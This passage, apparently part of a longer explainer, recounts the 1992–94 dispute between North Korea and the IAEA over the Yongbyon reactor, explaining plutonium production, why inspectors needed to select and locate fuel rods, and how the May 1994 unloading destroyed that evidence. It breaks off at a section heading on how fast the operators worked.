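# North Korea's 1994 reactor unloading and the lost evidence of its past plutonium production

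## The Yongbyon reactor and the plutonium question, 1986 to early 1993

In May and June 1994 North Korea removed all the fuel from a small nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. It refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, choose fuel rods and set them aside for measurement. The inspectors wanted to use the rods to check North Korea's claim that the fuel was the reactor's original load. If the claim was false, the country might already have enough undeclared plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA said that the unloading had ended its chance to find out from the fuel. An agreement to limit the training of AI models could face the same problem, since a developer could delete the records of past computing before anyone checked them.

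### How the reactor makes plutonium

Plutonium does not occur in nature in useful amounts, but reactors produce it. When uranium atoms split in a chain reaction, they release neutrons. Atoms of uranium-238, the form that makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, absorb some of these neutrons and turn into plutonium-239. The fuel therefore gains plutonium for as long as it stays in a running reactor.

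Used fuel, which has spent time in a running reactor, is still mostly uranium, mixed with a little plutonium and with intensely radioactive fission products, the fragments of split atoms. A tonne of used fuel from Yongbyon held less than a kilogram of plutonium, and nobody can build a bomb from the mixture. A weapons programme must first dissolve the fuel, extract the plutonium chemically and purify it. This process, called reprocessing, leaves waste containing traces of plutonium. According to *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Leventhal and Dolley, 1994), four kilograms of the separated metal, a lump about the size of an orange, is enough for a nuclear explosion.

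*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) gives the most detailed public description of the Yongbyon reactor from the time. Albright worked at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington and drew on interviews with American and IAEA officials. Construction began in 1980, and the reactor started up in 1986. It is a gas-graphite reactor, in which graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that the chain reaction can run on natural uranium, and carbon dioxide carries off the heat. Britain and France developed the type in the 1950s to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons, and most of the design is public. A country with its own uranium can run such a reactor without an enrichment plant, and Albright judged that North Korea could build one without much foreign help.

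North Korea named the reactor for its electrical output, 5 megawatts (5 MWe). Its heat output matters more for plutonium production, and outside estimates of it ranged from 20 to 30 megawatts, with 25 the figure usually used. Leventhal and Dolley reported that the reactor was not connected to generators or power lines until 1992, which they took as one sign that electricity was not its main purpose.

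The reactor's full load of fuel, called the core, was about 48 tonnes of uranium in some 7,700 rods. Each rod was roughly 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, weighed about 6.2 kilograms and had a magnesium alloy casing. The rods were stacked up to ten high in 812 vertical fuel channels in the graphite. A machine above the core could discharge, or remove, the used fuel only after the operators had shut the reactor down.

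Albright gave a simple formula for how much plutonium a reactor of this kind makes in a year:

plutonium (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the heat output in megawatts and C is the capacity factor, roughly the fraction of the year the reactor runs at full power. Multiplying the first three terms gives the year's heat in megawatt-days, and each megawatt-day yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium. At 25 megawatts and a capacity factor of 80%, the reactor would produce 7,300 megawatt-days of heat and about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. Albright thought 80% was close to the highest capacity factor this reactor could reach, and American officials told him that it had run poorly in its first years. The real output was probably well below the formula's maximum, though no outsider knew by how much.

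Burn-up is the energy produced per unit mass of fuel, measured in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). It indicates the amount and isotopic mix of the plutonium in the fuel. As irradiation continues, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241, so the mix of isotopes in a plutonium sample is a rough record of how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated the fuel.

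### The treaty and the late safeguards agreement

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 12 December 1985, shortly before the reactor started. The treaty's Article III requires a state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to detect any diversion of that material to weapons. The state has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force.

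North Korea took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force. Leventhal and Dolley traced part of the delay to a clerical mistake. The IAEA had sent the form for countries outside the treaty, North Korea pointed this out only when the 18 months were up, and the Agency then allowed it another 18. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the government then attached political conditions. (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, the country's official name.) The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, nearly five years overdue. By then the reactor had run for about six years without inspectors, and in 1989 it had stood idle long enough for the operators to have changed some or all of the fuel.

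*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the agreement. Article 62 obliged North Korea to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, as it stood on the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect. Article 53 obliged it to keep its accounting and operating records for at least five years. Article 71 let the IAEA inspect to verify the initial report. If the information North Korea supplied was still inadequate, Article 73 allowed "special inspections", which could cover places that ordinary inspections did not.

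An initial report lists the nuclear material a country has on a single day. If the country's reactor has never run, inspectors can check the list mostly by counting. North Korea's reactor had been running since 1986, so inspectors also had to judge whether the list was complete. They could do that only by working out how much plutonium the reactor had made since then and where it had gone.

### What North Korea declared in 1992

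The initial report arrived on 4 May 1992. Until then the IAEA officially knew of only two North Korean facilities, a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small assembly for experiments with chain reactions. The report added the 5 MWe reactor, a fuel factory, two much larger gas-graphite reactors under construction and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, toured the laboratory a week later. The building was 180 metres long and six storeys high, and Blix said it would count as a reprocessing plant once complete.

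North Korean officials told him that they had reprocessed fuel there only once, in the spring of 1990, using a small number of rods damaged in the reactor. According to Albright, these rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 90 grams and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* gives different figures for the same declaration, with 62 grams recovered out of about 90 grams in 86 broken rods. Either amount is a small fraction of what a bomb needs. The officials also said that their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in 1975.

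At this stage North Korea was unusually open. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, had promised the IAEA could see anything it liked, including facilities not on the initial inventory. Staff at the Radiochemical Laboratory let inspectors wipe surfaces and take samples of waste. They may not have realized how much this would reveal, since the Agency had just acquired much more sensitive methods of analysis through its work in Iraq. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American national laboratory, former participants recall that the North Koreans had no idea what a smear could show.

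Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and by July 1992 the results did not fit the declaration. Purification removes americium-241 from plutonium, and more then builds up at a steady rate as plutonium-241 decays, so the amount present shows how long ago the purification took place. Smears from the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handle freshly purified metal, pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which did not match the declared dates. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should also contain the same share of plutonium-240, but the share in the waste and in the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea showed inspectors, which implied that other rods had gone through the plant. Blix said of the product and the waste that "there are two gloves and they don't fit". The IAEA also calculated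 a higher burn-up for the fuel than North Korea had claimed, which implied more plutonium.

North Korea responded that old waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste and spoiled the comparison, and that the IAEA had not allowed for how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Neither explanation was absurd, and some American and IAEA officials told Albright that a few of the discrepancies would disappear if one accepted North Korea's account of how the reactor had run. The glove-box measurements were harder to dismiss, because mixed waste does not explain plutonium of three different ages on the surfaces where workers had handled the finished product. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its claims.

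### Grams or kilograms

The samples were good evidence that North Korea had reprocessed more than it admitted, but poor evidence of how much more. Smears can be used to date a reprocessing campaign and characterise the fuel, but the surface traces may look the same whether the operators dissolved ten rods or several thousand. To determine the quantity, the inspectors needed either the bulk of the waste or a reliable history of the fuel.

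The two possible explanations implied amounts of plutonium that differed about a hundredfold. In one, North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from the old research reactor than it had declared. Because that reactor was small, this would have produced at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium, a breach of the rules with little military significance. In the other, the operators had removed more rods from the 5 MWe reactor than North Korea had declared, and the extra plutonium could come to several kilograms, which could be enough for a bomb. In January 1993, a team of senior IAEA officials told the North Koreans that the Agency could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

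The waste seemed the more direct route. In the autumn of 1992 member states gave the IAEA information about two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, and American satellite photographs taken over several years showed how both had changed. One was an outdoor facility laid out like the waste stores used with Soviet research reactors. It was later covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a two-storey building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers had piled soil around its lower floor, making it look like a one-storey building. Earlier pictures showed trenches running to it from the laboratory, possibly for pipes. Inspectors had visited this building on 14 September 1992, before they had the pictures, and had seen only the upper floor.

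Waste at the outdoor facility might have come from the research reactor's fuel, and waste in the basement might have come from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Samples from both sites might have allowed the IAEA to determine which explanation was right. North Korea withdrew its earlier invitation and refused access. It said that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and it objected that the IAEA was acting on information from a third party, meaning the United States, which it regarded as a belligerent.

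### The special-inspection demand and the suspended withdrawal

On 9 February 1993 Blix invoked Article 73 and formally requested access to both sites, together with historical operating records and records of waste disposal. According to Fischer, the IAEA had never before tried to carry out a special inspection at an undeclared location. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency, looked at the satellite images and on 25 February called on North Korea to comply without delay. It told Blix to report back within a month. (Fischer gives the term as three months, but the text of the resolution has one.)

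North Korea replied on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT, which the treaty permits after three months if a state considers its supreme interests in danger. North Korea blamed the annual American and South Korean military exercise, Team Spirit, and called the inspection demand an attempt to expose its military bases one after another. The IAEA answered that military sites were not exempt from inspection, and offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. The offer led to no agreement. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with the safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which on 11 May called on the country to comply.

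After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) sets out Blix's position that the safeguards agreement therefore continued to apply in full. North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty that left it free to choose which inspections to accept, and it accepted none at the two waste sites.

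The remaining evidence was the fuel in the reactor. In April 1993 the IAEA expected North Korea to refuel within days and asked to watch, but North Korea replied on 1 May that it would not refuel soon. The rods therefore stayed in the reactor, and North Korea maintained that virtually all of them had been there since 1986. If that was true, nobody could have taken kilograms of plutonium from this reactor, and the discrepancies in the samples had to come from something much smaller. If the operators had replaced much of the fuel in 1989, the missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb. In its short history of the dispute, the IAEA describes establishing whether this was the reactor's first core as "vital".

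## February 1993: what the fuel rods could show about the reactor's past

In February 1993, the month Blix demanded access to the two waste sites, the IAEA also told North Korea what it would need when the operators next unloaded the reactor. Its inspectors would select some of the fuel rods as they came out of the core, set them apart and secure them for later measurement. A few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods would be enough, provided the inspectors knew where in the core each one had been. They needed the positions because of the reactor's physics and the two histories the IAEA was trying to tell apart.

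### The two histories of the core

North Korea said its operators loaded the reactor in 1986, removed some damaged rods during a shutdown in 1989 and left the rest in place. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001), a study from Stanford University and the Livermore weapons laboratory, puts the declared removals at about 100 rods. Of these, 86 went to the Radiochemical Laboratory. The others lay in the sludge at the bottom of the storage pond, too badly damaged to lift out.

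American officials suspected that the operators had replaced some or all of the core's fuel during the 1989 shutdown, and that the laboratory had then reprocessed thousands of old rods. Counting the rods in the reactor could not show whether this had happened, because replacing old rods with fresh ones doesn't change the total.

Both sides agreed that the reactor had stopped in 1989. North Korea declared a shutdown of about 100 days, according to an article on the website of IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons. The American public learned of it on 7 December 1993, when Les Aspin, the Secretary of Defense, said on television that the reactor had been down for 100 days. He thought the operators might have obtained enough plutonium for "a bomb, maybe a bomb and a half at the outside". Six months later another American official, whom Albright does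 not name, said that Aspin had given only an order of magnitude and that the true figure was closer to 70 days. Analysts had worked out a rough history of the reactor's power from satellite pictures of steam rising from its cooling tower, but the pictures could not show what the operators did inside the building while the reactor was off.

Changing the fuel may not have required a shutdown. Albright wrote that the operators had to stop the reactor before they could unload it, but May and colleagues wrote that the design allowed some fuel to be removed during operation. If May and colleagues are right, the operators could also have removed rods in small batches at other times, and satellite monitoring for long shutdowns would have missed it.

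The reactor's later use weakly supports the suspicion. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, gives three years as the standard life of a core in this reactor. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, list four operating periods between 2003 and 2018, each with its own core and little more than two years long. A first core still in place after eight years would be an exception. But the reactor ran poorly at first, so plutonium built up slowly and the operators had less reason to unload the fuel early. Jung and colleagues still treat both histories as possible.

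### How much plutonium a fuel change in 1989 could have yielded

In 1994, Albright estimated how much plutonium North Korea could have gained by replacing fuel in the reactor in 1989. The estimate depended on how many tonnes of fuel the operators had time to replace and how much plutonium each tonne contained.

Albright estimated the tonnage from the reactors at Calder Hall in Britain, which have a similar design. Each held about 10,200 rods, and two unloading machines and two loading machines could change them all in six weeks. Each unloading machine therefore removed about 120 rods a day, and one working at that pace would take about 65 days to empty the Yongbyon core. Albright assumed that the same machine would then need between half as long and just as long to insert the new fuel. A complete change would last 100 to 130 days, so in 70 days the operators could have changed between half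 and two-thirds of the core. With two machines they could have changed all of it. Nobody outside North Korea knew how many machines the reactor had in 1989, so he used a range of 25 to 50 tonnes. The disagreement over the length of the shutdown matters mainly if there was only one machine, because 100 days would then have been barely enough for the whole core and 70 days too short.

For the plutonium content, Albright turned to the samples that the IAEA had taken at the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plutonium in them was slightly more than 97.5% plutonium-239, with about 2.25 to 2.5% plutonium-240. American studies of gas-graphite reactors associate this mix with an average burn-up of 300 to 330 MWd/t. The plutonium in a batch of fuel follows from its burn-up:

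plutonium (kg) = tonnes of fuel × burn-up (MWd/t) × 0.0009

A tonne of fuel at 300 to 330 MWd/t therefore holds 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. Twenty-five tonnes would contain about 7 kilograms and 50 tonnes about 14. After a 10% loss in reprocessing, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kilograms of separated metal, which Albright thought enough for one and perhaps two weapons. By the same arithmetic, the 130 grams of plutonium in the rods that North Korea admitted reprocessing corresponds to about 450 kilograms of uranium, or some 70 rods, reasonably close to the declared 86.

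Albright offered the range of 7 to 14 kilograms as a credible upper bound. It rests on the assumption that traces of plutonium in the laboratory represent the average of all the fuel that might have left the reactor. To produce the full 14 kilograms, the reactor would have had to run at the equivalent of 25 megawatts for about 55% of the time from 1986 through 1989, although an American official said it had worked poorly for its first year and a half. If the operators changed only half the core, they would probably have taken the most heavily irradiated rods first, so the average burn-up of the whole core could have been lower. The same official put that average at only 200 MWd/t.

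Later estimates for a complete change of fuel are lower. May and colleagues thought that up to 50 tonnes of fuel could have yielded as much as 8.5 kilograms of plutonium. Jung and colleagues use a burn-up of 185 MWd/t for a core unloaded in 1989, which gives about 8 kilograms for 48 tonnes. Either amount would still be about enough for one bomb by the standards of the time.

### Why the core's total could not decide

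Measuring all the plutonium in the reactor would not have been enough for the IAEA to tell whether the fuel had been there since 1986 or was loaded in 1989. The older fuel should contain more plutonium if the reactor ran equally hard in both cases, but outsiders did not know how hard it had run.

Albright's formula for plutonium production multiplies the capacity factor by the length of operation, so a lower capacity factor over eight years can produce as much plutonium as a higher one over five. At the maximum rate of 6.6 kilograms a year, close to CISAC's figure of about 6, the reactor would have produced 53 kilograms in eight years. That total would have required at least one change of fuel, and few people believed the reactor had run so well.

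Albright expected the fuel that came out in 1994 to hold about 25 kilograms of plutonium, with an uncertainty of 30%, at an average burn-up of 600 MWd/t. At that burn-up, the 48 tonnes of fuel would have released 28,800 megawatt-days of heat, equivalent to 1,152 days at the reactor's full power of 25 megawatts. The reactor would therefore have averaged about 39% of full power over the eight years from 1986, or about 63% over the five years from 1989. Both are possible, because early faults could have lowered the average over the longer period, and the reactor could have run at the higher average once the operators had fixed them.

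In the table, this case falls between the low and high cases that Albright considered. The last two columns give the average share of full power at which the reactor would have had to run.

| Average burn-up of the core | Plutonium in the core | Operation needed since 1986 | Operation needed since 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MWd/t | about 17 kg | 25% | 45% |
| 600 MWd/t | about 25 kg | 39% | 63% |
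| 800 MWd/t | about 33 kg | 55% | 85% |

Albright thought that a burn-up of 400 MWd/t was probably too low whether the fuel was the reactor's first core or its second. To reach 800 MWd/t, a second core would have needed 85% operation for five years, which he found hard to believe. A very high burn-up would thus have favoured North Korea's account that this was the first core, but a burn-up in the expected range would have fitted both. Jung and colleagues use estimates that also overlap, with 600 to 700 MWd/t for a first core unloaded in 1994 and 500 to 700 MWd/t for a second.

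Reliable operating records could have resolved the ambiguity. Inspectors could have added up all the heat the reactor had produced since 1986 and compared it with the heat implied by the burn-up of the fuel in the core. If the total was much larger, other fuel would have produced the rest. However, North Korea had supplied few such records, and American intelligence agencies had no precise figures for the reactor's power during its first years.

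### Why the inspectors needed each rod's position

The neutron flux in a reactor is the number of neutrons crossing a given area each second. It is highest near the middle of the core and lower towards the outside, where neutrons escape. According to Albright, fuel in the centre of a core like this has a burn-up several times that of fuel near the edge. The flux also falls towards the top and bottom, so even the ten rods in one channel differ in burn-up.

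A rod's burn-up depends on the neutron flux at its position and on how long it was there while the reactor ran. A rod with low burn-up might have spent eight years at the edge of the core or a much shorter time in the middle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central rod gains 0.8 MWd/t for each day at full power and an edge rod gains 0.3. Suppose the reactor ran for the equivalent of 400 full-power days before the 1989 shutdown and 752 after it. An edge rod loaded in 1986 would finish with 346 MWd/t after all 1,152 days, while a central rod would reach the same burn-up in 432. An inspector who found the two rods in a storage pond, with no record of their positions in the core, could not tell from burn-up alone which had been in the reactor longer.

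Knowing the positions, the inspector could compare the rods with the pattern that reactor physics predicts. The next table uses the same invented numbers for three possible histories.

| What happened in 1989 | Central rod in 1994 | Edge rod in 1994 | Ratio of centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators replaced nothing | 922 MWd/t | 346 MWd/t | 2.7 |
| Operators replaced the centre only | 602 MWd/t | 346 MWd/t | 1.7 |
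| Operators replaced everything | 602 MWd/t | 226 MWd/t | 2.7 |

Replacing only the central rods upsets the pattern, because the new rods have too little burn-up for their position compared with those at the edge. Such a partial replacement was a serious possibility, since a single machine could have replaced only part of the core in 70 days, and operators short of time would have had good reason to start with the central rods, which contained the most plutonium.

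If the operators replaced all the fuel, the ratio stays at 2.7, and the core looks like a first core in a reactor that ran for fewer days. Inspectors would need evidence of when the fuel was irradiated, as well as its total irradiation.

Knowing each fuel rod's position in the core would also have helped to test one of North Korea's explanations. An IAEA official told Albright that, according to North Korea, the arrangement of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to regulate the reactor, had reduced the neutron flux on one side of the core in the early years. Chemical impurities in the fuel might also have made the flux uneven. North Korea supplied no operating records to support its explanation. Fuel rods from matching positions on opposite sides of the core could have shown whether one side had received less irradiation. Without the positions, low readings could have come from either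 an uneven flux or newer fuel.

### How measurements could date the fuel

Specialists can measure burn-up without opening a rod. Many fission products emit gamma rays that pass through the metal casing. With a detector beside the rod, specialists can identify these products by the characteristic energies of their gamma rays and estimate how much of each is present. Caesium-137 is useful for this because its half-life, the time in which half of it decays, is about 30 years. Most of what formed in 1986 would still have been there in 1994.

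Plutonium provides a separate check. The share of it that is plutonium-240 rises with burn-up, and by Albright's figures would be about 3% at 400 MWd/t, 4.3% at 600 and 5.6% at 800. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously, releasing neutrons. May and colleagues proposed counting these neutrons to estimate the plutonium-240 in a rod and, from this, how much plutonium the reactor had made. They warned that the reactor's operating history would be hard to reconstruct accurately from this measurement alone.

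Caesium-137 and plutonium-240 give little information about dates. The americium method that the IAEA had used on the glove-box samples does not apply directly to these rods either, because nobody had purified their plutonium.

Fission products with different half-lives can help show a fuel rod's history, because the short-lived ones still present come mostly from recent operation and the long-lived ones from the whole irradiation. Cerium-144, for example, has a half-life of about 285 days, so almost all of it from a reactor's first years is gone after eight years, while most of the caesium-137 remains.

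If two rods reach the same total burn-up under steady irradiation, one in eight years and the other in five, the five-year rod must have produced energy faster. When the reactor stops, the five-year rod contains nearly 60% more cerium-144 than the eight-year rod but a similar amount of caesium-137. The ratio of cerium to caesium therefore distinguishes an older rod from a newer one.

The Yongbyon reactor did not run steadily, which makes it harder to tell a first core from a second. A first core that received little irradiation before 1989 and much more afterwards would resemble a second core. Measuring several fission products, including caesium-134, would narrow the possibilities. Caesium-134 has a half-life of about two years and forms mainly when ordinary caesium absorbs a neutron, so its amount depends on both the timing of the irradiation and the neutron flux at the rod's position.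 An inspector who knows the position can correct for the flux.

Measurements from many positions would have strengthened the analysis further. Every rod loaded in 1986 had gone through the same runs and shutdowns, although the neutron flux varied by position. If North Korea's account was true, a single operating history should explain all the measurements. A history that fit the rods at the edge of the core but not those at the centre would suggest that fuel had been replaced. The result would still have been somewhat uncertain, because it depended on a calculated map of the flux and on how accurately the instruments could measure fuel with low burn-up.

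Some of this evidence would not last. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that inspectors had to measure both the total plutonium in the used fuel and certain fission products to find out whether North Korea had diverted any plutonium. US Department of Energy officials told GAO that the plutonium measurement could wait until North Korea allowed it, but that the short-lived fission products would become harder to measure. Only about 1% of a rod's cerium-144 remains after five years. Once such isotopes are too weak to detect from outside the rod, specialists have to take it apart for analysis. For this fuel, that would have been much more expensive and difficult, and would probably have meant shipping highly radioactive rods abroad.

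### The measures the IAEA specified

In January 1993 an IAEA task force summarized the discrepancies in North Korea's declaration and recommended a set of measurements on the reactor fuel. The following month, the Agency told North Korea in full what safeguards measures it would require during refuelling. The IAEA describes them as the "selection, segregation and securing of certain fuel rods" and calls them indispensable at the time of the discharge.

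Inspectors had to select rods as they came out of the reactor, because they could then see which channel each rod came from and its place in the stack. They had to segregate the chosen rods to keep them from getting mixed with thousands of similar ones, and secure them so that nobody could exchange or alter them before the measurements. The minister Alastair Goodlad told the British Parliament on 6 May 1994 that the IAEA had asked to inspect the refuelling and to make sure that the rods were sealed for later analysis, according to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament's debates.

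The IAEA said the later measurements were meant to confirm that nobody had diverted fuel from the reactor in earlier years and that the rods coming out belonged to the first core. On the second point, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors, Citing Evasion, Leave N. Korea* reported that physical analysis of certain rods would show the Agency how old they were. The IAEA's published account does not list the positions the Agency wanted or the isotopes it intended to measure. The cerium and caesium examples above are general reactor physics, and the Agency may have planned a different combination of measurements.

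Albright put the sample at "a few hundred" rods from specific locations. This fit the IAEA's usual practice, which, according to GAO, is to select rods in advance to obtain a representative sample, measure them and use the results to estimate the plutonium produced in the core.

A sample of 300 rods would have been large enough to detect the removal of a bomb's worth of plutonium. Four kilograms of plutonium would require about 14 tonnes of fuel, or nearly 2,300 rods, at the burn-up Albright assumed for 1989, and about 3,900 rods at the lower burn-up Jung and colleagues use. If the operators had replaced that many rods, between 30% and 50% of the core would have been newer fuel, and an evenly spread sample of 300 would have contained roughly 90 to 150 newer rods. A much smaller sample could have revealed that rods had been replaced, but a larger one would also have shown which parts of the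 core were new and reduced the effect of measurement errors.

The plan also worked whether the operators had changed the fuel during the long shutdown or at some other time, because any substantial group of newer rods would have had less exposure than the older rods around it. But the analysis needed an independent record of where each rod had been. North Korea later proposed working out those positions from gamma measurements and a calculated flux, which reversed the procedure, in documents published as IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994).

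### What the rods could not settle

Even if the rods in the reactor had clearly shown that North Korea had replaced earlier ones, they would not have revealed where the missing plutonium was. Nor could they show whether the laboratory had reprocessed all of the earlier rods, how much plutonium it had lost in the waste, or whether anyone had made the plutonium into a weapon.

How well inspectors could estimate the missing plutonium from the rods depended on how many rods the operators had replaced. If they had replaced only part of the core, the remaining original rods would still contain evidence of the reactor's operation before 1989. In the invented example, original rods would show 1,152 full-power days and replacements 752. Inspectors could use the 400-day difference to estimate how much plutonium the missing rods had contained. If the operators had replaced the whole core, no rods from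 the early years would remain in it for comparison. The measurements might establish that this was a second core, but inspectors would have to estimate the plutonium in the first from operating records, reprocessing waste or traces in the reactor's structure.

If the sample had shown that the first core was still in place, it would have ruled out a large diversion from the 5 MWe reactor, but it would not have explained why the glove boxes contained plutonium from three separate years. Nor could rods from that reactor have excluded the small research reactor as another source. Undeclared reprocessing of the research reactor's own fuel could explain a few tens of grams of plutonium. May and colleagues later estimated that the operators could have produced more, something under four kilograms in total, by placing natural uranium in the research reactor specifically to make plutonium.

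These limits became part of the later argument. In *Letter Dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, Pak (1994) complained to Blix that North Korea had suggested in February 1993 that the IAEA could clear up the discrepancies by checking the fuel rods during refuelling. Pak, who headed the country's atomic energy department, wrote that the IAEA's secretariat had rejected this because it said the rods could not resolve the discrepancies. He accused the IAEA of now calling the measurement essential after earlier denying its value.

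Pak's letter gives only North Korea's side of that exchange, and even on his account the two positions are compatible. The IAEA needed the rods to find out whether this was the first core, and the waste sites to find out how much reprocessing had taken place and what had gone through the plant. It said it needed both the rods and the sites to determine whether North Korea had produced grams or kilograms of plutonium. In 2001 May and colleagues reported that, if the IAEA followed Blix's recommendations, it would not even try to verify the initial declaration until North Korea opened both waste sites.

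## April to early June 1994: how the core was emptied

On 19 April 1994 North Korea told the IAEA it would refuel the 5 MWe reactor "at an early date". The operators had already shut the reactor down, and Albright reports that they planned to start unloading as soon as 4 May. North Korea had still not agreed to the selection of rods the IAEA had requested in February 1993, and the two sides had about two weeks to reach an agreement.

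Relations between North Korea and the IAEA were already poor. The IAEA carried out no inspections in the country between September 1993 and March 1994, and in December Blix told the Board of Governors that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about the facilities North Korea had declared. In January, after talks with the United States, North Korea accepted limited inspections for what it called "continuity of safeguards". *Letter Dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994) contains a foreign ministry memorandum that explains the term. (This is Pak Gil Yon, the ambassador to the United Nations, not Pak Yong Nam, the head of the atomic energy department, who wrote to Blix.) Such inspections were to show that nobody had diverted nuclear material since February 1993, when full inspections stopped, and did not cover anything earlier. Inspectors came in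 March on these terms, but North Korea kept them from some of the agreed work at the Radiochemical Laboratory, and they had still not finished when the refuelling notice arrived.

### Watching without choosing

North Korea was willing to let inspectors watch the refuelling but not select rods during the unloading. On 3 May a foreign ministry spokesman said that inspectors could attend, check that no fuel went missing and keep all the discharged rods under seals and cameras, according to the text in Pak's *Letter Dated 5 May 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (1994). He said that North Korea had not held up visas for the five inspectors the IAEA had picked, and that it would allow measurements of the rods once it had settled the whole nuclear dispute with the United States. If the IAEA insisted on selecting rods during the unloading, he said, the operators would go ahead on their own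 schedule.

This refusal followed from the idea of continuity. Inspectors could confirm that nobody removed a rod on its way from the reactor to the storage pond by watching it move, but selecting rods from known positions and keeping them for analysis would provide evidence about the reactor's whole history. North Korea classed the selection of rods as "ad hoc inspection", work meant to verify its initial report, and said it could not accept this while its withdrawal from the NPT was suspended. In another statement that the IAEA circulated, it argued that merely setting rods aside already amounted to taking samples. The IAEA rejected North Korea's distinction and said that the scope of its inspections could not depend on the country's political talks with a third party.

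The IAEA did not send inspectors to the start of the refuelling, so none were at the reactor when the unloading began. In a telex of 21 May, published in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 21 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), Pak Yong Nam complained that the Agency had promised to send two on 26 April, to remove its seals and watch the refuelling, and three more later. He said it had broken the promise because North Korea would not let the inspectors select rods. The IAEA's report to member states that September did not mention a promise. If the Agency did hold its inspectors back for this reason, the decision is understandable, because attending on North Korea's terms might have looked like accepting them.

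### The start of unloading and the message of 12 May

IAEA seals show whether someone has opened the equipment they are attached to, but they cannot prevent it. North Korea had asked the IAEA to remove the relevant seals so that unloading could start on 4 May. When no inspectors came, the operators removed the seals themselves and began to unload the reactor.

Judging by messages from the time, the unloading began between about 4 and 12 May. On 3 May the spokesman still described it as something North Korea would do if the IAEA persisted, and on 12 May Pak Yong Nam told the IAEA that the operators had "just started". Accounts of the crisis often give 8 May as the starting date, which is a reasonable estimate in the middle of that range, but Pak named no day when he defended the decision on 21 May.

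His message of 12 May also said that North Korea would let inspectors select channels and secure rods, even with the unloading under way, if the United States held another round of talks that ended North Korea's "unique status" as part of an overall settlement. North Korea also wanted the IAEA to act impartially and not to use the concession for any other purpose. Pak Yong Nam pointed out that the opportunity to select rods "still remains", because the operators had only just begun. North Korea evidently understood that this opportunity would run out and was using it to bargain.

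Washington wanted the steps in the opposite order. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reported that the United States would hold a third round of talks only if North Korea allowed inspections of its nuclear programme to go forward. The IAEA refused to tie its inspections to those talks. None of the three gave way, and the reactor's operators kept removing rods.

The IAEA replied that unloading the reactor without the measures it had requested was a "serious violation" of the safeguards agreement, and Blix reported this to the Security Council on 19 May. Inspectors had returned to Pyongyang on 17 May, after North Korea agreed "as an exception" to let them complete the work left over from March, and they attended the refuelling from the next day. The IAEA asked North Korea to postpone further unloading until the two sides had arranged for rods to be selected.

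North Korea refused on 21 May, citing the state of the reactor and technical safety. Its spokesman had already said on 3 May that the refuelling could not be delayed any longer for safety reasons, but neither he nor Pak Yong Nam explained what the danger was. Later that month, the IAEA concluded that there were no technical or safety objections to any of its proposed procedures. North Korea did, however, agree to receive IAEA officials for talks. *Row over North Korea refuelling Yongbuyon reactor* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, attributes this to an official message from China, citing a diplomat in Beijing.

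### The Pyongyang talks

The talks ran from 25 to 27 May. The IAEA team began by asking again to select rods and keep them apart. North Korea refused, and the two sides discussed its alternative. Under this proposal, the operators would record which channels each basket of fuel came from, and the Agency would reconstruct the rods' positions later. The team visited the reactor, spoke to the operators and asked for the proposal in writing, which North Korea supplied on the last day.

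In a statement on 28 May that the IAEA circulated, a North Korean spokesman claimed that the two sides had reached an understanding that selecting fuel rods was unacceptable in principle. This is hard to believe, since the IAEA asked again to select rods three days later. The spokesman acknowledged that they had not agreed on North Korea's method either, but said that the operators were already using an improved version of it. The IAEA team left Pyongyang on 28 May, though the Los Angeles Times reported that two inspectors stayed behind.

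### How fast the operators worked

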